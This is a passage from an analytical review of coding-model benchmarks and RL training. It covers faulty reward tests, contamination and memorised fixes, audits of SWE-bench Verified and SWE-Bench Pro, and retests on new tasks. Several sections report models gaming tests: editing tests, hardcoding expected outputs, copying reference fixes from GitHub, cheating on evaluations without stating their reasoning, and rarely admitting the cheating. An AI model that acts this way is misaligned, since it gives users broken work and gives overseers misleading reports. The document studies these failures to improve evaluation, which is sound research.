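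Jin and colleagues' full method gained 14.4 points on the main benchmark, but only 4.5 on another benchmark of web applications and 2.2 on editing code in several languages. They don't compare how well the gains carry over under the different rewards, so a graded reward may help a model learn its training tasks without making what it learns more general.

Surge AI's researchers partly credit detailed instructions. They argue that a model can learn to meet every requirement only if the task states the requirements and the grader checks them, whereas a real bug report often leaves out something that the hidden tests check. The argument is reasonable, but none of these experiments varied only the level of detail.

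Model size may also matter. Xie and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters, while Surge AI's had between 122 billion and a trillion. A large model may already be able to write a good test and need only a little training to start doing it. But size alone can't be sufficient, because Jin and colleagues' model has 124 billion parameters and showed only modest transfer. The training methods differed too. Xie and colleagues trained models to imitate whole attempts, which may overwrite other skills more than RL does. In its coding and office experiments, Surge AI also trained only a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, and earlier research suggests that this preserves more of a model's existing abilities.

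The two sides may also disagree less than it appears from their scores. Xie and colleagues changed the task from repairing code to writing a test that exposes the fault. The six benchmarks in Surge AI's coding experiment vary in size, subject and harness, but none focuses on writing tests for someone else's repair. A more decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on expert-written tasks and another on the same number of pull requests, with the same reward. It would then test both copies on SWT-Bench and a set of vague requests from real users.

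## Experiments on the reward: faulty tests and shortcuts

RL reinforces whatever passes the tests, which helps only if passing them means the code is right. A model becomes less likely to write correct code if the tests reject it, and may learn to satisfy tests without solving problems if they accept wrong code. Such a model could do well on any benchmark with similar tests and still disappoint its users, even if its developer never tried to imitate a benchmark.

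### An audit of 2,001 training tasks

A task qualified for SWE-Gym if the old code failed its tests and the reference fix passed them. This check shows that a model can earn the reward, but the tests may still reject some correct fixes or accept some incorrect ones. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-Gym for both kinds of error and measured their effect on training.

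To find false negatives, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct fix, each model's coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail. The agents then ran the tests on these fixes. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models judged a reasonable reading of the issue. In 374 less clear cases, the models reviewed and debated each other's fixes, which cleared 171 tasks.

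Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue never requests. In a typical case from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, a user reports that removing a permission that doesn't exist raises no error, although Amazon's own service raises one. The hidden test requires the right type of error and an exact message that the issue doesn't give. Both agents' fixes failed because they raised the right error with a different message. After the researchers added one sentence to the issue stating the message, a small model that had failed all eight attempts passed seven out of eight.

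To find false positives, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches (code changes) from the same small model that had passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both Claude and GPT judged it wrong and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code, showing that the patch broke something that used to work. By this rule, 26% of the passing patches were wrong. In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, a patch passed every test but ignored an existing option called `into`. Five of the six passing patches for that task were wrong.

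Both percentages are uncertain. Running the code proves that a test rejects a particular fix, but whether the fix is reasonable is a judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the audit's verdicts, and both agreed with it on 33 of 45 suspect checks, so 55% may be somewhat too high. Of 15 supposedly wrong patches, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. On the other hand, the rule for wrong patches misses incomplete fixes that break nothing, and for a further 37% of passing patches, the two models did not agree that the code was correct.

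### Which errors reach the model

False negatives, where tests reject correct fixes, were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved in eight attempts had such tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In the larger pool the sample came from, labels that human annotators had made for another project show a similar difference, 61% compared with 21%.

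Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks but does little good, because the model would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the sample, faulty tasks that the model never solved supplied only 0.9% of the groups it could learn from, while faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%.

In another pandas task, the model has to add a warning for when users pass JSON data to a function in a certain way, but the issue doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test passes only if the warning matches the original developers' two sentences exactly. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the original wording passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore made the model more likely to write those particular sentences.

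The model had probably read those sentences in later versions of pandas during pre-training, so training rewarded it for remembering them. Recalling the original fix would help on benchmarks built from well-known open-source projects but not on a company's private code. Rewarding recall could therefore widen the gap between benchmark scores and real work, though the researchers did not test this.

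### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four sets of 512 tasks. The first was the original sample. The second, the audited set, had the same mix of difficulty, but its tasks had either passed the audit or received a clearer issue text. The third added stricter tests to the audited tasks, and the fourth replaced the never-solved tasks in the original sample with easier ones. The researchers trained the model three times on each set, with 80 rounds of RL per run, and tested it on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the public part of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent.

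| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with stricter tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On each benchmark, some runs with original tasks did better than some with audited tasks. But averaged over the two benchmarks, all three audited runs improved more than all three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not have the same effect.

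The difference in transfer matters more for Sutskever's account. Training on the original tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.0 points but left the score on SWE-Bench Pro, which covers other programming languages and ran in a different setup, unchanged. Training on audited tasks raised the two scores by 5.4 and 2.4 points, a transfer ratio of about 0.4. So what looks like narrow learning from benchmark-like tasks may partly result from faulty rewards. Three runs per task set are too few to be sure of this, since SWE-Bench Pro scores varied by about two points between runs.

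Faulty rewards may also do more harm as training goes on. On 100 other SWE-bench Verified tasks, the models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 rounds and fell to 48.0% by the end, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The researchers can't tell how much of the benefit came from removing misleading rewards and how much from adding hard tasks the model could solve. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, which is little compared with what developers usually pay for a task.

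### Stricter tests made no detectable difference

To make the set with stricter tests, the researchers turned their scripts into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been earning rewards. With them, the average score was 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

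Throughout training on the audited set, the new tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the 143 tasks. That share should have grown if RL were teaching the model to exploit weak tests, which is one rival to Sutskever's account. Rewarding the model for passing the new tests also made little difference. In the two runs that allow a comparison, it passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model that had never trained on them. The wrong patches seem to be careless mistakes that RL made neither more nor less common.

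The experiment used a model with 9 billion parameters and 80 rounds of training, however, so it can't settle the question for commercial models. RL can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has found it in some attempt, and a larger model in a longer run has more chances to find one. Three quarters of the wrong patches also still earned rewards. The benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches, so the scores could have missed a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, Arctic-SWE, that did report a gain from stricter tests. It used 4,889 tasks chosen because their tests were too loose, but ran each training setup only once.

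A different approach is to reward the model for writing good tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a test an agent writes for its own fix often accepts wrong code, because the agent can misread the issue in the same way when writing both. During RL, they created faulty variants of each fix and gave extra reward when the model's test caught them. On the same set of fixes, the share of wrong ones that the model's tests rejected rose from 73.0% to 87.4%. RL that rewarded only correct fixes achieved about a third of that improvement. The share of issues the model solved on its first attempt also rose, from 35.2% to 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 15.7% to 20.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, though some of that gain must come from the reward for correct fixes.

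### Shortcuts in finished models

Larger models do take shortcuts. To measure how often, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. For example, if a function should return 4, they changed the test to expect 5 or added a second test that expects 5. They told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by taking a shortcut. Some models edited the tests anyway, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value it expected.

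When tasks were made impossible by altering one value in each, GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. When they were made impossible with contradictory pairs of tests instead, GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half.

Those models date from 2025. Anthropic has more recent figures from its own set of impossible coding problems, though they may not be comparable with the earlier results. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this later model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished.

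Other companies' models don't all show the same improvement. METR, an independent evaluator, measures coding tasks by how long they take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It normally counts attempts that break the rules as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that other ways of treating those attempts raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

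SWE-bench hides its tests, which prevents the shortcuts seen in *ImpossibleBench*, but a model can still search for the published fix. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and coding models, compared models' scores in a standard harness and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of tasks in the first and 82.0% in the second. Cursor concluded that standard scores mix coding ability with access to known fixes, and said that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. These differences are substantial, but Opus 4.8 still passed most tasks in the stricter harness, so looking up answers can't be the main reason it does well.

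Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing every trace of the answers from the environment. Nearly all of the models still searched for the answers. Gui argues that they learned to do so in training environments where the answers were available. This is plausible, since RL would reinforce a successful search just as it reinforces a real solution, but the study compared finished models and didn't train one with and without such leaks.

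### Fitting the visible examples

A model can also fail users without breaking any rule, by building something that works only for the examples it has seen. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, which are programs that use a language model for a recurring job such as translating scientific papers. For most tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two examples, and the researchers then tested its work on six other cases.

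In 11 of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Overfitting explains only part of this drop, because the hidden cases were designed to cover requirements that the examples left out, and many of the agents crashed or ran out of time.

Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent had to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark. On average, the score rose by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Two DeepSeek models sorted incoming jobs by keyword and supplied ready-made instructions for the categories they had seen. This raised their visible scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points and lowered their hidden scores by about 15 points each. Some of the average difference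 is due to luck, because the researchers kept whichever version had scored highest on the visible cases. Developers who choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score face the same problem.

Researchers studied similar failures in automatic program repair long before SWE-bench. They use the term "overfitting patch" for a fix that passes all the available tests but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an estimate that such patches inflate SWE-bench scores by 6.2 points on average. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that software engineering researchers usually check for overfitting patches, whereas AI papers tend to report only whether the tests passed.

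Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, paired fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with tests that the same model had written from the issue alone. Of 229 fixes that passed the model's own test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The share was 33.0% for the older GPT-4o. Revising the code until it passed the model's own test produced 22 more Claude fixes, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests.

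One of these revised fixes was for a Django page that displayed JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The model's test used one simple piece of data, which the revised code displayed correctly. The hidden tests also included data that can't be written as JSON. Django should show such data unchanged, but the revised code mishandled it.

### Telling reward hacking from narrow learning

The Django fix was a real attempt at the task, but it covered too few cases. Writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer is reward hacking. Both kinds of code pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden test results alone can't distinguish them.

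*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 systems, including a database and an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The paper treats this whole gap as reward hacking. One agent had clearly cheated, delivering a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. In other cases, though, the features worked alone but didn't share information properly, which is more like poor engineering.

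In *SpecBench*, weaker models had larger gaps. This suggests that poor engineering explains much of the gap, because weaker models may lack the skill to make the parts work together. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, more capable models generally took more shortcuts, although newer Claude models took fewer than an older one.

Changing the instructions tests more directly whether models take shortcuts because they lack skill. On the puzzle tasks with contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate of shortcuts from 92% to 1%, with no significant effect on its ordinary scores. Letting the model hand an impossible SWE-bench task back to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%. An instruction not to take shortcuts can't give a model the ability to write a general solution, so these shortcuts weren't due to a lack of skill.

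Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench*, but fixes written without seeing the tests can still be too narrow. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the model's own test from it and reported only whether the code had passed, 13 of the 18 revised Claude fixes that passed it still failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Testing on new tasks of the familiar kind also helps distinguish a narrowly learned skill from a table of expected answers, as it does with memorised answers. The skill should still work on the new tasks, whereas the table fails on the first new input.

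Asking a model about its own cheating is less reliable. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning doesn't always help either. The Decoder reported that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol once considered whether an action would break the rules and then took a different prohibited action, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

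## Audits of benchmarks: memorised answers and broken tests

SWE-bench's tasks come from pull requests, as SWE-Gym's do, and have similar faults. During 2026, several groups audited SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, task by task. Their findings are relevant to two alternatives to Sutskever's explanation, memorised answers and faulty tests.

### The problems that o3 kept failing

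By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. It examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported.

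OpenAI judged that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix that the issue leaves open. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the issue never requests, and a further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. By that count, 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and is now labelled "Flawed".

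One flawed problem comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint's pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants a parameter written `a: str = None` to appear as `a : String` in the diagram.

The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it:

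`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue doesn't mention this function. A model could make pyreverse draw the right diagrams with a function of another name, or with no new function, and still fail, because Python would stop with an error at the test file's import line before running any of its tests. To pass, the model has to use that exact name and put the function in the file the tests import from. It might guess the name, since `get_annotation` follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`.

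In other problems, the tests check more than the model was asked to do. One pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gives the model only the last issue but tests all three, so models often fix the bug they were given and still fail.

OpenAI's sample consisted of problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was bound to contain mostly strict tests. Models can pass tests that are too lenient, so problems with such tests tend to be left out of a sample chosen this way.

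### What the models could recite

OpenAI also suspected that models had seen some of the problems in training, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might be older than that. It then implemented the setting.

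The model could have learned about this setting outside SWE-bench, since Django's release notes describe it and many Django programmers know it. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added at least 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

OpenAI searched for memorised answers more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, tests and reference fix, and 15 turns to get details from the other model. GPT-5 could vary its instructions and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated each reply for contamination, from "none" to "strong", and a second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

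All three models recited details of some problems, but some of the examples OpenAI published are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. In the most striking one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a problem about Django's username check. It named the issue and wrote out the fix, with `\Z` in place of `$` in both patterns and the correct line numbers. It recalled the issue text less accurately, attributing to the bug report the pattern that Django eventually adopted, although Robert Grosse had proposed a slightly different one.

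GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and produced the two lines that the real fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. The real fix puts them after that code. GPT-5.2's version would break logins on any site that supplies the username under another name.

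The Claude example is even weaker evidence of a leaked answer. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, so it had clearly memorised part of the library. But those lines are from the old code, which any model can read when it opens the file, and the fix deletes them. GPT-5's question had also described what the change did. Claude therefore may not have memorised the fix.

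A model that can recite a fix may also be able to solve the problem without remembering it. Grosse's report already suggests a corrected pattern, so a model with no memory of the problem should solve it easily. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recite, or compare a model's success on remembered and unfamiliar problems. The probe therefore shows that contamination reached models from three companies, but not how many points it added to their scores.

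OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that improvements increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The 82 flawed problems are reason enough to retire the benchmark, but to support its stronger claim about training exposure, OpenAI would need to measure how much that exposure raised scores, which it didn't do.

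### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and then dropped

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, the data company that created it, had tried to limit contamination by drawing the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which presumably make commercial developers warier of training on the code. In its probe, OpenAI found some contamination there too, but it was much rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

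*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some were unsolvable because the tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from looser test limits. Scale AI had limited the first runs to $2 and 50 turns per task, and the top models, including GPT-5, scored about 23%. When Deng and Da removed the cost limit and allowed up to 250 turns, GPT-5 scored 36.3% at its high reasoning setting.

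OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter compared instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for leaderboards to publish audit results along with their scores.

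The two sets of figures imply that the best model passed a good many broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound, and a model that passed all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 72.6%. The rest of its score must come from broken tasks:

80.3 − (100 − 27.4) = 7.7 points

That is about 56 tasks. The engineers' count gives a minimum of 14.4 points, or about 105 tasks. Both minimums assume the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 109 of the 200 broken ones.

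Memorised answers would explain this, but so, among other things, would broken tasks that are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 3.6 points of its score (or 5.0 by the engineers' figures) must have come from tasks with strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions.

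A strict test rejects many correct fixes, but a model that follows the project's conventions may happen to write one that it accepts. A model may also find the answer online. During work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI's revision of the benchmark, one leading model copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark, enough to account for either minimum without any memorisation, though nobody has shown that the 80.3% score involved such copying.

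### Names that the instructions leave out

The pylint problem is an example of what Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls a specification-oracle gap, in which the tests require information that is missing from the instructions, such as a name, a file path or an exact message. Ding found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that depends on an unstated name or path that a model could not infer.

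Across 35 published runs, the parts of the software with such a test failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. This gap might arise because harder tasks have more hidden names, so Ding also checked the effect directly. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, so one name can make otherwise correct code fail completely.

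Removing the affected tests left the leaderboard's ranking mostly unchanged, although the hidden names favoured models that reproduced the original names. A benchmark with this fault can therefore rank models fairly well while understating how often each one succeeds.

How often the fault occurs seems to depend on how the benchmark was built. In four other benchmarks, Ding found it in at least a third of the tasks where the instructions were release notes or model-written summaries, but in almost none where the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. Vague instructions do no harm by themselves. *TestJack* (2026) classes the instructions as underspecified in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, but the official tests accept either reading in the two tasks it discusses in detail.

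In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how many points models lose to overly strict tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged a task if both models thought that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks already known to be overly strict or fair, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The instructions for one flagged Django task call for a date form that doesn't crash on extremely large numbers, but the tests also require it to return exactly `0-0-0`.

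Aggarwal and Hu then used Claude to loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and regraded 2,186 failed code changes from the 30 best submissions. This time, 61% of the changes passed. Counting all the passing changes as correct would raise scores by up to 12 percentage points.

The true effect is smaller, because a looser test also lets some wrong code through. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the changes that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the changes the researchers inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug.

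### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI went further than these audits and rebuilt its benchmark. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that AI auditors had flagged. In all, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. It added missing requirements to the instructions but didn't rewrite any tests to match the instructions. For each repair that came out of the engineers' review, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed.

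One repaired task was to scan the applications installed on a Mac. When the scan could not read an application's name, models used the name of its folder, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No model had solved the task in the earlier runs. All five systems in the comparison solved it once the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the tasks, and that the weakest of 11 systems passes 87.2%. Discarding troublesome tasks accounts for little of these high scores. Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 remaining tasks, so even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, it would have passed 87.3% of the original 731.

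This makes the gap between benchmark scores and real work harder to explain. If strict tests lowered the scores, models were better at these tasks than the scores suggested, and their disappointing results in ordinary work must have another cause.

The repairs also make the benchmark slightly less like ordinary work. Users often leave details out of a request and accept any sensible choice, whereas the repaired instructions specify whatever the tests require. Adding details from the reference fix can also reveal too much, a problem *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines. Scale AI found 22 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro whose instructions revealed parts of the solution or the tests.

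### Which way the flaws push a score

Some SWE-bench Verified issues also contain the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several that include the reference fix verbatim and name the files to change. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) counted 37 problems with the solution in the issue or in the discussion below it, although models normally receive only the issue.

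| Flaw | Effect on scores | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the instructions omit | Lowers them | 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro (Aggarwal and Hu) |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers them | 15 Pro tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*) |
| Grading software or set-up fails correct code | Lowers them | Up to 247 Pro tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*) |
| Tests miss part of the request | Raises them | 4.1% to 9.4% of Pro (OpenAI) |
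| Instructions give away the solution | Raises them | 22 Pro tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*) |
| The model remembers the fix | Raises them | Unknown |

Far more tasks have flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them, but the number of flawed tasks is a poor measure of how much the flaws change a score. Many of the 247 repairs to grading software may never have changed a result. Lenient tests are also harder to notice, because people seldom investigate why a solution passed.

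Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing code changes from the 30 best submissions. Those submissions score roughly 75% on average, so the rejections would lower their scores by about 15 points. That is close to the 12 points that overly strict tests might be taking off. Both estimates are rough, and new tests can also be unfair, so it isn't clear whether scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low overall. Faulty tests are therefore a weak explanation for the benchmark gap as a whole, though lenient ones must contribute something.

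An auditor also can't tell from a benchmark's tasks whether developers trained their models to do well on it, because contamination can happen without RL that targets the benchmark. For example, SWE-bench takes some of its tasks from Django, whose fixes are public, so a model can learn them in pre-training even if its developers never considered SWE-bench.

Developers can also train models towards a benchmark that has no faults. A developer could train a model on thousands of pull requests that resemble the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, but not on the tasks themselves, and the model could then solve nearly all the tasks without cheating. An auditor would find fair instructions, accurate tests and correct code. The score of 99.4% could reflect such training, broad programming skill or, to some extent, memory, because the fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Scale AI's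 revised procedure blocks web access during the test, which prevents a model from looking up a fix but not from reproducing one it memorised in training.

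## The same models on new, private and reworded tasks

Audits show that models remember some fixes, but not how much this raises their scores. Researchers can estimate the effect by giving the same models tasks that they can't have seen. The main difficulty is that the new tasks may simply be harder. A model's drop has two main parts:

drop = extra difficulty of the new tasks + inflation of the old score

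Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, both score 80% on an old benchmark, but on new tasks A scores 65% and B scores 55%. The 15 points that both lost may only mean that the new tasks are harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both scores equally, B's old score was inflated by 10 points more than A's. The comparison can't show how much A's old score was inflated.

### Two earlier retests

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare image-recognition programs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed, and the better programs lost slightly less than the others. If years of tuning to the original test set had inflated the scores, the newest programs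 should have lost the most. The researchers concluded instead that the new photographs were a little harder. When they chose photographs that people had found easier to label, the drop disappeared.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, compared models' scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with their scores on a new set called GSM1k. People wrote the roughly 1,200 problems in GSM1k to match the old ones in difficulty. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, but some others scored up to 8 points lower on the new one. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old problems, a sign that they had seen those problems before, tended to lose more points.

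### Two models with almost the same score

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 had nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug repair. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists them at 80.8% and 80.2%. Badertdinov and colleagues also tested both models on SWE-rebench, their leaderboard of recent GitHub issues. On 48 tasks from January, Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% and M2.5 solved 39.6%, according to the news site AI-RADAR (2026). Opus 4.6 scored 29.1 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified and M2.5 scored 40.6 points lower, so M2.5 dropped 11.5 points more.

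SWE-rebench (2026) gives results for another 57 tasks, from February. Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% and M2.5 scored 54.6%. The drop shared by both models shrank to 15.5 points, but M2.5 still dropped 10.1 points more than Opus 4.6.

The SWE-bench Verified scores came from the developers, who use their own harnesses. The programmer Simon Willison published results from the same month that were all produced with one harness, and the two models were still level. The table compares those results with SWE-rebench's, in per cent. The January figures come from AI-RADAR and from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, which copies part of the leaderboard.

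| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, February | Drop to February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 42.1 | 62.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 60.0 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 37.9 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8 | 39.6 | 54.6 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | | 52.5 | 23.3 |

The five models with scores for both months scored 13 to 21 points higher in February than in January, although the models had not changed. The tasks were different, and SWE-rebench had changed its method. It removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt, and for some tasks it began to supply the names of functions that the tests call. The size of the shared drop is therefore very weak evidence about the models.

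Even the extra drop can be misleading when it comes from a single month. In January, GLM-5 fell 6.8 points further from its SWE-bench Verified score than Opus 4.6 did, but in February it fell slightly less. M2.5's extra drop is more convincing because it appeared in both months, though M2.5 solved only about six fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 in each.

### Why M2.5 might have lost more

Memorised answers would explain M2.5's extra drop. Both models came out after the January issues were written, but so soon afterwards that their developers are unlikely to have trained on them. There are at least three other explanations.

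M2.5 may have been trained unusually heavily on Django and SWE-bench's other projects. The 57 February tasks came from 46 repositories, and a model trained heavily on a few famous projects could score lower on others without having memorised any fixes.

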